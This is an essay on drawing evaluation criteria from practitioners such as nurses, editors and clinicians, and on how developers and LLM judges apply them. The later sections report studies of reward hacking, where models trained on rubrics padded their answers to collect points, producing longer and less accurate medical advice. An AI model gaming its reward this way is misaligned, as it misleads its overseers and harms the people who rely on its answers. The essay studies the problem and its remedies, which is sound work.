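Surveys save less effort than they seem to. In the brain haemorrhage study, preparing and testing the questionnaire took 57 of the survey's 81 hours. Researchers also rarely repeat surveys, although repeatability is one of their advantages. Among the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, one reported four rounds of a survey and another compared answers before and after an election, but almost all the others collected data only once.

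AI interviewers may fill part of the gap between a form and a conversation. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to ask homeowners about windows and doors, with a planned budget of about $5,000 for each. An AI system asked 139 people questions aloud and followed up on their answers, 154 people recorded answers to fixed questions, and professional moderators interviewed 24. For the same budget, the AI interviews uncovered the most customer needs. They matched the human interviews in depth, although people sounded more engaged when they spoke to a person. The participants were consumers discussing home improvements, so the study is weak evidence of how openly a nurse would tell an AI interviewer about mistakes on her ward. Participants also never hear one another, so an AI interviewer can't replace the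 discussion in a workshop.

### Survey first or workshop first?

When a team has a long list of possible topics and only a day with practitioners, it makes sense to send a survey first, as Li and colleagues did. Woudstra and colleagues similarly suggest starting with a survey to explore what people want, then using focus groups when the team needs a decision. The survey can also show where people disagree, so the team can invite reporters from both sides. It records what people thought before hearing each other, which helps the team judge how much the discussion changed their views.

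The workshop may miss the same topics as the survey. If the editor's list doesn't mention how a summary presents disputes, nobody can rate that topic highly and it won't get a session. She can reduce this risk by starting the survey with an open question, before respondents see the list, and by leaving part of the workshop free for unplanned topics.

Holding the workshop first is better when the team doesn't yet know what to ask. Participants supply criteria in the words people in their job use, and the survey then measures how many others share them. For example, if three reporters at a workshop complain that AI summaries make disputes sound settled, the editor can survey 400 reporters to find out how many agree. She should first ask a few reporters who weren't at the workshop to read the survey question aloud and explain what they think it means.

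She should also avoid just asking whether they agree, because most people will. It would be better to show them two summaries of the same meeting, one of which keeps the dispute and is 60 words longer, and ask which they would publish. If only a few choose the longer one, she can use the survey to check whether they are the reporters who cover planning disputes.

Conversation can also come both before and after a ranking. In *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how to replace an ageing software system, researchers interviewed stakeholders individually and sorted what they said into 40 themes. They then took the findings to a workshop of 14 people, who worked towards consensus using a procedure based on the Delphi method. Everyone could speak privately before the group met, and the group could then correct the researchers' interpretation.

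In *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (2026), researchers drafted eight principles for AI agents at work, with several criteria for each. Workshop participants ranked the principles on paper before discussing the results with people in similar roles. The researchers then held twelve interviews to find out why people ranked the principles as they did. The core questions focused on each person's top three. A team deciding which criteria to drop would also need to ask about the bottom three.

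## What do practitioners know that they do not say when asked?

Workshops, interviews and surveys depend on what people can put into words and are willing to say. A nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can explain how she knows. She may also give a confident explanation that is wrong. Or she may know exactly why an AI-written handover note is useless and decide not to tell her manager. Repeating the question is unlikely to help in any of these cases, but other methods can.

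### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

In the 1960s, the philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out that people know more than they can tell, and he called this tacit knowledge. Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say which features we used. Similarly, an editor may see within a few lines that the writer of a summary misunderstood the meeting, yet struggle to write a criterion that would catch the fault.

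*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) surveyed 1,039 employed Americans. More than 80% said they knew things about dealing with clients and managing projects that their employers' documents and training materials did not cover. This figure probably includes both knowledge that people can't state and knowledge that they could state but nobody has written down, such as when the hospital pharmacy closes. The main objection to calling expertise tacit is that much of it may just be unwritten, and a better question could bring it out.

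Knowledge that people can't state may still show in what they do. The Bulwark's *An Unexpected Role for AI in the Workplace* describes a study of workers who used an AI chat assistant. Productivity rose by 35% among the least skilled but not at all among the most skilled, as one would expect if the software had learned the best workers' habits and passed them on without anyone having to describe them. But a hospital that rejects a system usually has to explain why, and for that it needs criteria that people can read and dispute, which a pattern inside a model doesn't provide.

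### Reasons that sound right but aren't

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, they asked shoppers to compare four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one, according to *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. They gave other reasons for their choice.

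An editor could make the same mistake. She might say she rejected a summary because it was biased, when a clumsy opening sentence had put her off.

Scholars disagree about how far the experiment generalises. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection should be able to report here. For example, a shopper who says that one pair felt softer may be describing her experience correctly, even if she doesn't know that the pair's position affected it. The stockings were also identical, whereas two council summaries usually differ. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because psychologists cited it constantly but no experimental research programme continued its work.

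People's mistaken beliefs about their own reasons matter less when a team is collecting criteria, because a criterion doesn't have to explain anyone's past choices. If readers need to know the votes, "Reports every vote" is a good rule, even if an editor disliked a particular summary for some other reason. Mistaken reasons do more harm when a team asks people why they preferred one output and turns the answers into a rubric.

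### Preferences that form during the question

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when somebody asks for it. In experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a modest win over one with a small chance of a large win, but put a higher price on the second bet. If they had been reporting a fixed preference, they should have put the higher price on the bet they chose.

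The Geneva panel may have formed its minimum standards partly when asked for them, since few people have a number for transparency in mind before a researcher requests one. An editor asked how many points to deduct for a misattributed remark is in a similar position.

The main objection is that people do bring some preferences with them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings of chatbot answers by 1,396 crowdworkers and found that some people consistently cared more about length than others did. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also gave length less weight when they rated later ones. A nurse who rejects a note with the wrong dose clearly had that standard before she saw the note.

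Weights and cut-offs are therefore more doubtful than the criteria. A team can ask for them in two ways, for instance by having participants assign points and then choose between two summaries, and see whether the answers agree. If they don't, the group may have to agree on an answer through discussion. The team should then report the result as a decision, not as a measurement of what people already wanted.

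### What people keep to themselves

Practitioners sometimes have good reasons not to give an answer they know. A nurse may think that the hospital bought the wrong software, or that the real problem with handover notes is that the ward has too few staff. Both are hard to say in front of the person who signed the software contract. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, warn that experts may also avoid disagreeing with one another for professional reasons.

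Practitioners are also likely to leave out informal shortcuts. Suppose that on busy nights, nurses skip most of the note and rely on a two-minute conversation. If they describe only the official procedure in the workshop, the team will write criteria for the full note without knowing that nurses often skip most of it.

Practitioners may also fear that they are helping to replace themselves, which is reasonable because developers can use a good rubric to train a system as well as to test it. In Cullen's experiment, some workers watched a video explaining that employers can use workplace data to train AI, while others watched a similar video without that point. The first group said they would be more likely to refuse monitoring and to withhold documentation of their work. Among people with useful information in personal messages or AI prompts, that group was also about 6% less willing to share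 any of it. These are modest differences in what people said they would do.

In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 61 professionals in sales, marketing, management and human resources work through a realistic problem, explain their reasoning and discuss it with simulated colleagues. A language model turned this material into reusable advice, and participants decided whether to share it in an imagined company repository. When the advice was for human professionals, 30 of 31 participants agreed to share it. When it was for AI systems, 23 of 30 agreed. Participants in the AI group worried about being replaced and losing control of their knowledge.

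Most people still said yes, and the sample was small. A refusal is visible, but somebody who doesn't want to train a replacement can attend a workshop, agree that accuracy is important, and keep the useful details to herself.

People aren't always so guarded. Klein and MacGregor, who interviewed firefighters and other experts in the 1980s, found that some volunteered because they wanted a record of their expertise. That record was meant to help other people, often trainees, which may have made the experts more willing to talk. A hospital can make candour easier by keeping managers out of the room, using an outside facilitator and promising in writing what it will not do with the answers. Credit may help too. Song's participants expected to be more willing to share if they received credit and kept control, and they expected this to make more difference with AI than with people. *Creating AI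 Coworkers*, a registered field trial, tests whether recognition and career rewards persuade employees to build AI versions of their own expertise.

### Watching the work and correcting the output

A researcher who follows a nurse through a shift can see which part of the handover note she reads first and when she gives up on it and phones someone. If she phones three times to ask when a patient last had pain relief, the note should probably have included that information. She might never mention these calls in a workshop, because they are a routine part of her job. *From Factory Floor to 'Collectively Intelligent' Solutions* (Juurinen and Granroth, 2026) combined this kind of observation with co-design to build a forest-industry company's data platform, so that it would reflect what frontline workers knew from physical experience.

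Practitioners also raise practical objections more easily around real equipment. *Participatory AI* (2025) describes a LEGO project in which quality-control workers helped design an AI system that shows where to measure a part. The workers rejected augmented-reality glasses in favour of ordinary screens, a preference that a survey about the AI's accuracy would have missed.

Observation has drawbacks. People may follow the rules more closely when someone is watching, and a rare emergency probably won't happen on the chosen day. The researcher also sees what the nurse does but has to guess why.

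Asking a clinician to think aloud as she reads an AI-written note reveals some of the reasons for her judgements. She says whatever comes into her head, so she has less time to construct a tidy explanation. But talking can slow her down or change how she reads, and she can't do it beside a patient. Thinking aloud also works badly for the quickest judgements, because someone who recognises a problem at a glance may have nothing to report except that it looked wrong.

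Correcting real outputs is easier to arrange, because many practitioners will have to do it anyway. Suppose an editor revises fifty AI summaries and moves the main decision to the top in forty of them. The team can show her the pattern and ask whether "leads with the main decision" should be a criterion. The team still has to interpret the edits, since some will only reflect house style, and she may leave a sentence alone because she missed an error in it. Seeing so many outputs may also change her standards.

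Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *It Doesn't Know Anything About my Work*, involved workers in benchmarking an AI assistant at a manufacturing site. The complaint in the title points to a failure that a general benchmark could easily miss, since an assistant may be fluent about manufacturing and still be useless to someone who needs to know about one particular machine. They report that the workers' knowledge of their own setting gave a more detailed and accurate picture of the assistant's performance and helped to improve the assistant. The abstract gives no scores and no comparison with an evaluation that left the workers out, so the study supports asking workers but does not provide a basis for estimating how much they add.

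### Reconstructing a hard case

The critical decision method is an interview in which an expert goes back over one difficult incident. Klein and MacGregor developed it with firefighters, who make many decisions too quickly to explain them at the time.

1. **Choose an incident.** The interviewer asks for a case in which experience mattered. A fire chief chose a burning tanker truck that had overturned on a highway ramp in the morning rush hour, with a second tanker about fifty feet away. It had happened 18 months earlier, and he had never dealt with a tanker fire before.
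2. **Hear the whole story.** The chief headed for a column of black smoke, although the dispatcher had given a different location. He saw that the tank had ruptured lengthwise and felt relieved, because an explosion was less likely than if it had split in half. The injured driver told him it held a full load of jet fuel. He called for foam and kept his crew back until protective streams of water were in place. Later a storm sewer behind him exploded into flame.
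3. **Build a timeline.** The interviewer and the expert put the events in order and note what the expert knew at each point. The chief had assessed the rupture and learned what the tanker was carrying within about thirty seconds of arriving.
4. **Find the changes in understanding.** The driver's answer added detail to a problem the chief already understood. The sewer explosion changed the problem, because burning fuel was now spreading underground and he could no longer manage everything himself. He called another alarm and put the next chief in charge of the sewers.
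5. **Question each decision.** What information did the expert have, and what else could he have done? What might a less experienced officer have got wrong?

If workshop facilitators had asked this chief what an AI-written incident briefing should contain, he might have said "the location and the type of vehicle". His story suggests more useful criteria, such as whether the briefing includes how the tank has ruptured, what the tank contains and whether fuel could reach the drains.

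One story can't show which of these details matter in general, so researchers usually collect several. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the method to ask 19 nurses from three neonatal intensive care units about necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease in low-birth-weight babies that is easy to miss at first. Each nurse described a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease and then, if she could, one in which she had suspected it wrongly and one in which she had missed the early signs.

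Nursing textbooks often listed the signs without separating early from late. The nurses knew that almost any early sign could be harmless on its own, so they looked for combinations. One or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling abdomen, made them watch more closely. Two or more together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, usually made them call a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, meant calling the doctor at once. A hospital could turn this into a criterion for AI-written notes, for instance that a note must list such signs together, with the time each appeared.

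Militello did not test whether the rule identifies sick babies correctly, and the nurses already knew how each case had ended. She expected the 14 most experienced nurses to use different strategies from the other five, but found few differences. She suggests that two years on the job may be enough to learn the strategies. If so, a team may not need to recruit the most senior people, who are often the hardest to book.

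The method still relies on memory and on people's accounts of their own thinking, so Nisbett and Wilson's doubts apply to it. Klein and MacGregor found it particularly hard to identify the cues behind the fastest decisions. A team also learns little from hard cases about routine work, which produces most notes and summaries. Hard cases may be most useful as test cases. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) describes how researchers used such interviews to write realistic training scenarios about sepsis for nursing students, and a team could write test scenarios for an AI system the same way.

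### Do stated standards predict what people accept?

In the published research, no one seems to have drawn up criteria for an AI system with practitioners and then checked whether those criteria predicted what the same people accepted or rejected at work. The study of the British X-ray service comes close, because staff found false alarms less tolerable in use than they had expected. But it compared only what staff said before and after using the system, not what they did.

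Older research on doctors did compare what they said with what they decided. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) showed 35 British GPs 13 pieces of information about each of 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol. The GPs rated how likely they were to prescribe each patient a cholesterol-lowering drug. The researchers used regression to estimate how much each piece of information affected each doctor's ratings, then asked the doctors what had influenced them.

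| Information about the patient | Said it influenced them (of 34) | Ratings showed a clear influence (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 31 | 22 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 27 | 16 |
| High blood pressure | 32 | 8 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |

The GPs were usually right about what they had ignored, but they often said they had used something when they hadn't, or had used it too little for the analysis to detect. A list of criteria from practitioners may therefore include several that they don't apply. But the GPs were choosing from a complete list, so the study can't show what they would have forgotten in an open discussion.

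Practitioners may have better insight into their own judgments when the task is simpler or more realistic. *Factors influencing GPs' decisions on the treatment of hypercholesterolaemic patients* (2000) reports on 38 Swedish GPs who judged written descriptions of real patients, each containing eight pieces of information. Most GPs used only two or three of these, and the researchers concluded that the doctors understood their own strategies well.

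In the chatbot ratings, whether people's stated priorities matched their preferences depended on how the qualities were measured. Before their conversations, the crowdworkers rated the importance of seven qualities, such as being factual. Chen and colleagues then scored the chatbots' answers for each quality using simple text measures. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority did not clearly favour answers that scored higher on it. But the measure for "factual" counted numbers and capitalised words, which is a poor test of factual accuracy. When the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people did favour models that seemed strong on the qualities they had prioritised. Of all the features measured, length was the most strongly associated with ratings, but the survey had not asked about it.

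People may also convey more through their choices than through descriptions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), AI agents predicted people's decisions better from examples of their choices than from instructions they had written. With well-selected questions, the agents needed only two choices to predict as well as they did from the instructions. The study was about risk preferences, and a newsroom would probably need more than two examples to convey what makes a good summary.

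An editor can test this herself. She saves her criteria, records for a month which summaries she publishes, corrects or discards, and has someone else score them all against the list. If she published six summaries that each left out a vote, the criterion they failed may still be right. Likewise, the GPs probably should have considered family history, and Evans and colleagues suspect that they didn't because nobody can weigh so many factors by intuition. The editor should reread the six summaries. If the missing votes were all to adjourn, she may want to reword the criterion, but if one was to close a school and she didn't notice the omission, she should keep the criterion.

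## What happens to the criteria once developers and automated judges apply them?

A nurse who helps write criteria for handover notes in a workshop may never see what the hospital's developers do with them. Someone still has to decide which criteria to keep, who or what will score the notes, and whether the scores will also train the system. These decisions can change the standard as much as anything the nurse said.

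### One chatbot, from first draft to final scores

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 12-week study of one project in the summer of 2025. Three developers at a private US university were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The practitioners were experts affiliated with the university's teaching centre, whose consultants give such advice in person. One researcher joined the team, observed it for about 71 hours, and interviewed the developers and experts near the end.

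The developers first needed examples of good advice. They hoped to record real consultations, but learned that recording could damage lecturers' trust in the service. Four staged conversations produced too little material. The team then built a simulated lecturer and paid 18 experts by the hour to type replies to its questions, which produced just over 130 conversations. These were enough for testing but not for training, so the developers generated 1,000 synthetic conversations modelled on them. They didn't have time to check the synthetic conversations before training the chatbot on them.

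The developers also wrote the first draft of the criteria, using online advice about good teaching consultations. They found their own list too generic and held three 90-minute sessions, each with two paid experts. Each session had four parts.

1. The experts heard about the project and about the automated judge that would apply the criteria.
2. They read the developers' draft and edited it in a shared document.
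3. They compared some of the chatbot's answers with the judge's ratings.
4. They tried the chatbot themselves.

The experts were supposed to improve the criteria the judge used to rate the chatbot. They found it hard to keep these roles in mind and often described what they wanted from the chatbot instead. One said it took a minute "to figure out what we were actually doing".

When the experts disagreed with the judge's ratings, they clarified the wording, adjusted the scales and added context. But they couldn't run the judge again to see whether an edit had helped, and Szymanski's team says this is why the edits stayed minor. Lack of time may also have limited the edits. The experts also saw a finished draft before writing anything of their own, which may have narrowed their thinking, as it did in Nguyen's pilots. One expert asked to see the criteria beforehand, which would allow more time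 but could narrow their thinking further.

The developers next asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers. For each conversation, an expert had to read the whole exchange, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating and a justification. This soon proved too tedious, so the developers took over the rating, believing they had worked with the experts long enough to know how the experts would apply the criteria. They also adjusted the automated judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the manual ratings, which now included some by the developers.

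Szymanski and colleagues report no check of how closely the developers' ratings matched the experts', so it is hard to know how closely the developers applied the experts' standard. An expert could have done a small check, for instance by rating ten of the same conversations without seeing the developers' ratings. The study covers one small team at one university, but other teams with little time and money could easily make the same choices.

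### Dropping a criterion that everyone passes

The project's technical lead had a rule that if most scores on a criterion were perfect, perhaps it was not important and the team should try another. This is sensible if the only aim is to tell two models apart, because a criterion that every system passes adds the same number of points to every total and can't change the ranking.

However, a criterion can be important even if it doesn't distinguish between the systems. Every system a hospital tests may pass "the note is about the right patient". If the developers drop that criterion and a later update starts mixing up patients in neighbouring beds, the scores won't show it. The hospital can keep a short list of criteria for comparing systems and a longer list of checks that every new version must pass. With an automated judge, the extra checks cost very little.

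Perfect scores can also mean that the test cases are too easy or the judge too lenient. Before dropping the criterion, the developers could give the judge a note about the wrong patient and check whether it flags the error.

The university team also had a conflict of interest, because it was deciding which criteria were useful while comparing its own chatbot with a standard GPT model. A team in that position may unintentionally keep the criteria that favour its own system. A practitioner who doesn't know which system produced which answer could choose the criteria instead.

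### How well do automated judges apply experts' criteria?

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Across 13 studies that reported raw agreement, LLM judges matched experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Across ten that reported kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, the median was 0.78. Many of the judges were older models such as GPT-4o, so these figures are mostly of historical interest.

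Whatever the model, an automated judge's measured accuracy depends on how agreement with experts is defined. In the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51%. An editor who hears that a judge is "83% accurate" should therefore ask whether it had to match the majority or just one expert.

Results from newer models are similar. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, a Qwen model from 2026 agreed with legal experts on 79% of rubric items, for a kappa of 0.59. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with human graders in medicine and science. The models' macro-F1 scores were between 79 and 81 out of 100, within the range of agreement between human graders on similar benchmarks.

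A judge's overall agreement with humans can hide a criterion that it applies badly. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The judges' majority vote agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.74, about the same as the best single judge. But kappa was 0.97 for "No Referral", which applies when a reply never mentions professional help, and only 0.34 for "Embellishes", which applies when a reply builds on the user's delusion. The first is easier to recognize. A hospital could leave the referral check to the judge and have clinicians check for embellishment.

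Good outputs may also be harder to judge than bad ones. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two automated judges on three research systems. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the strongest. Some of the difference may come from kappa's sensitivity to the share of passes, but a team should still recheck its judge when the system being judged improves.

#### When judges agree with one another

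When several judges disagree about a criterion, the wording may be the problem. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting such criteria helps. They used five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, to find the parts of a rubric that caused the most disagreement. Another model then rewrote those parts, using the judges' reasons but no human ratings. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of parts chosen at random from the rest.

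On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed parts of the criteria raised agreement between the judges by 0.069, from 0.577, on a measure similar to kappa. Rewriting the other parts had almost no effect. The judges' agreement with the experts did not improve, and the rank correlation between their ratings changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement detectably improved.

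The rewriting may have settled ambiguities in ways the human raters did not intend. For example, all five judges could apply "recent changes" to mean changes in the last day, when the nurses who wrote the criterion meant the last shift. Han and Kim ran the judges at low reasoning settings, and three of the five were small models, so larger models at higher settings might do better. Still, agreement between judges is not evidence that they are applying the practitioners' standard, and checking that requires asking the nurses what they meant.

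### Letting practitioners test the wording themselves

The teaching experts wanted to change a criterion and immediately see how the scores changed. Some developers had asked for something similar. In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024), eight data scientists and engineers tried a tool that let them describe criteria in their own words. One struggled because he had to write his criteria before seeing any outputs. Participants also wanted to know straight away how often the judge agreed with them.

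*EvalAssist* (2025), a later tool, lets users test a criterion on a few examples, reword it and test it again before running it on a large set. For example, an editor could change "reports the votes" to "reports every vote" and see which of twenty summaries now fail. She should then test the final wording on other summaries, because she may have tailored it to those twenty.

With help, people without technical training can turn their own criteria into measures. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) worked with 18 members of the public who had no AI training, most of whom had taken out a loan. Participants described what fairness meant to them, turned it into measures and saw how a credit-rating model performed on them. One participant's measure was the chance that the model would correctly rate a foreign worker as good credit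 despite past late payments. When participants couldn't express an idea in the study's tool, a researcher wrote the code during the session. Sessions averaged about 95 minutes per person, so this would take a lot of time with a large group.

People may not improve their criteria even when they have a live tool. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes eight experts, from healthcare, education, law and AI evaluation, who used a scoring tool called Attune. They inspected the criteria at the start, rarely returned to them, and spent most of the remaining time steering the scores in other ways. On average, they rated their sense of control at 4 out of 5.

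That may be a good way to correct a judge, but it can leave the reason for a correction out of the rubric. If an editor keeps lowering the scores of summaries that bury the main decision, a colleague who reads her criteria won't learn why. The team should look for such patterns after the session and ask her whether to add them to the rubric.

### Do practitioners' criteria improve evaluation?

Researchers could score the same outputs with criteria from practitioners, criteria from developers and a generic list, then check which scores best predict an independent result, such as which notes nurses on another ward have to correct. No published study seems to have done all of this.

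The university project manager guessed that developers' criteria would get the judge to "six out of 10" and that experts could raise this to nine, but the team did not test the guess. Research on model-written rubrics usually doesn't show whether experts' criteria are better either. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) notes that most papers evaluate a generated rubric by comparing it with an expert's. This comparison can show how well a model imitates an expert, but not whether the expert's rubric was any good.

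In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), twenty clinicians wrote rubrics to test software that turns recorded consultations into clinical notes. Each of the 823 cases had rubrics from two clinicians. Each clinician compared three to five notes, chose the best and the worst, and then wrote the rubric. An automated judge used the rubric to score both notes three times, and the team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest. A language model also wrote one rubric per case.

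The researchers used all three rubrics to rank ten notes per case from each of seven versions of the software. The table gives the range of median rank correlations between the rubrics, where 1 means an identical order.

| Versions of the software | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and the model's |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

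At first, the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than with the model's, which suggests that the clinicians shared a standard that the model's rubrics didn't capture. This gap in agreement later disappeared. By then, the median score had risen from about 84% to 95%, and at least a quarter of the scores were perfect. The rubrics were therefore being used to rank notes that differed very little, and one clinician complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference".

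Shah and colleagues also credit the change to better model-written rubrics. That is hard to accept, because the model apparently wrote each rubric only once and the team reused it for every version, so only the notes had changed. A model's rubric cost about $0.02 and a clinician's about $29.50, so a team might reasonably use the cheaper ones for routine checks. But the result doesn't show that model-written rubrics catch serious errors in weaker notes as well as clinicians' rubrics do.

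The acceptance rule also limits what the study can show. Clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed. The rule ensures that the judge can reproduce the clinician's choice, but it excludes sound rubrics that the judge can't apply. Clinicians said that treatment plans, who said what, and patients' emotions were particularly hard to turn into criteria. The team did not apply the same test to the model's rubrics, although doing so could have shown directly whether they reproduced clinicians' choices better than the clinicians' own rubrics did. The software's maker, Canvas Medical, funded the work and employed or contracted four of the researchers.

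There is better evidence that practitioners have different standards from lay users. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to choose the better of two answers to 7,034 medical questions. The physicians' choices matched the original users' only 60% to 64% of the time. A hospital that relied on users' preferences would therefore often reward answers that physicians wouldn't choose. This is a good reason to involve physicians when medical safety is at stake, but it doesn't show that a rubric captures what they know.

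### When the rubric becomes a reward

Developers can also use a rubric to train a system by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores each one against the rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A gap between a criterion's wording and its purpose might cause a few wrong scores in a test, but during training the model can learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking.

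Some errors in applying criteria come from the automated judge. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and examined the criteria that the model newly passed at each stage of training. Three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these passes early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge in training, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-4o-mini accepted, for example, answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or mentioned the right topic without making the required point.

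A stronger judge doesn't make up for an incomplete rubric. After a system was trained with the stronger judge, leading models using the rubric chose its answers over the untrained system's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same models chose the untrained system's answers on 78.4%. The trained system's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

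The rubrics gave 90% of their weight to things an answer should include and less than 9% to correctness or things to avoid. Practitioners' criteria can have a similar imbalance. In HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the shares were 76% and 22.5%.

#### Buying back the points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines a reward that simply adds up the points. Training with it raised a small model's score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations from 26.6 to 32.1, but the model's score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required it not to bury the referral in a long answer.

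The researchers could see the problem before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model can therefore gain more reward by adding easy details than by getting the main decision right.

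One remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only when the answer meets every criterion in the group. Suppose an editor has five criteria worth one point each. Two require the summary to report the vote to close a school and say when it will close. The other three cover the venue, the attendance and some background. A summary that omits only the vote scores 4/5 = 0.8 if she scores each criterion separately. If she groups the first two, the summary also loses the point for the closing date and scores 3/5 = 0.6.

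The paper's method, ProRubric, also adds a condition to each group that cancels the group's credit if met, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric raised the score on the physicians' consensus criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without reducing coverage of the other criteria. The reply about the baby's fever became half as long and met both criteria. This score is still far below the untrained model's 54.1, partly because points gained in one group can still offset points lost in another. An automated judge did the scoring, and both models were small, so the size of the effect may differ in larger systems.

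*RubricArmor* (2026) describes other remedies, such as leaving out random criteria at each training step so that the rubric keeps changing. The paper's own method repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. Practitioners can help by keeping some criteria out of training and by reading the trained system's answers without consulting the rubric. A nurse who reads a whole note may notice that it is useless even though it meets every criterion she wrote.

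### Who can refuse, and what do they get?

In the university project, experts could suggest changes, but the developers decided who would rate the answers and which criteria were useful. The physicians who worked on *ClinAlign* had more power over the wording. GPT-5.1 drafted each rubric, one physician revised it, and another checked the revision. About a quarter of the rubrics went back for another round because the two physicians disagreed. But agreeing on a criterion's wording does not give anyone a say in how a company will use it.

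A hospital could give nurses a limited veto, for example by promising not to drop or weaken a safety criterion without their consent. An unlimited veto would let one person block the whole test. Limiting the veto to a few criteria and asking for a written reason would make it easier to accept.

Pay varies widely. Lyu and colleagues paid 111 physicians $24 an hour for 632 hours of work, or about $2.16 per finished example. Shah and colleagues calculated their costs at $100 an hour. The tasks differed, and local wages may have too, but a low cost per rubric can reflect low pay as well as an efficient method. Hourly pay also covers only the session, even though a company may use the criteria for years.

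Crediting experts costs less than paying them. Shah's paper thanks its clinicians by name, and five of them are co-authors. Crediting people is harder once developers have turned their advice into synthetic data, as the university team did. One expert there was uneasy about helping to automate the job and said of the simulator, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks". The experts were willing to contribute partly because they trusted the university, and they said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial project.

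Szymanski and colleagues recommend consent forms that state whether contributions will be used for training, evaluation or deployment. They also suggest licences that restrict later use, and authorship or shared rights for contributors. Ownership may be hard to arrange, because several people can shape one criterion and nobody can reasonably own the idea that a summary should report every vote. It is simpler to agree on uses. Nurses could let a hospital use their criteria to test software but require it to ask again before using the criteria for training. The hospital has to settle this before training, since it can't easily remove the criteria's influence from a trained model.

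Critics fear that participation can be merely for show. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing" and of projects that exploit the people they involve. Abeba Birhane and colleagues, in *Power to the People?* (2022), argued that it was unclear what meaningful participation in AI requires. In the university project, one expert said that knowing the designers would give the tool credibility with lecturers. Involving experts can therefore help promote a product even if they changed very little about it.

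The best reply is that limited consultation can still improve a measure. The gap Nguyen's participants found in the definition of erasure would be just as real if the researchers had paid them badly or ignored their other suggestions. But a team that relies on this reply still has to show that its test is better, and it shouldn't tell people they share control when they don't.

A team that says it designed a test with practitioners can let others judge that claim by recording who proposed each criterion, who changed or dropped it, and why. If nurses proposed ten safety criteria and the developers dropped nine, "co-designed with nurses" would be a misleading description of the test, even if the one they kept was excellent.
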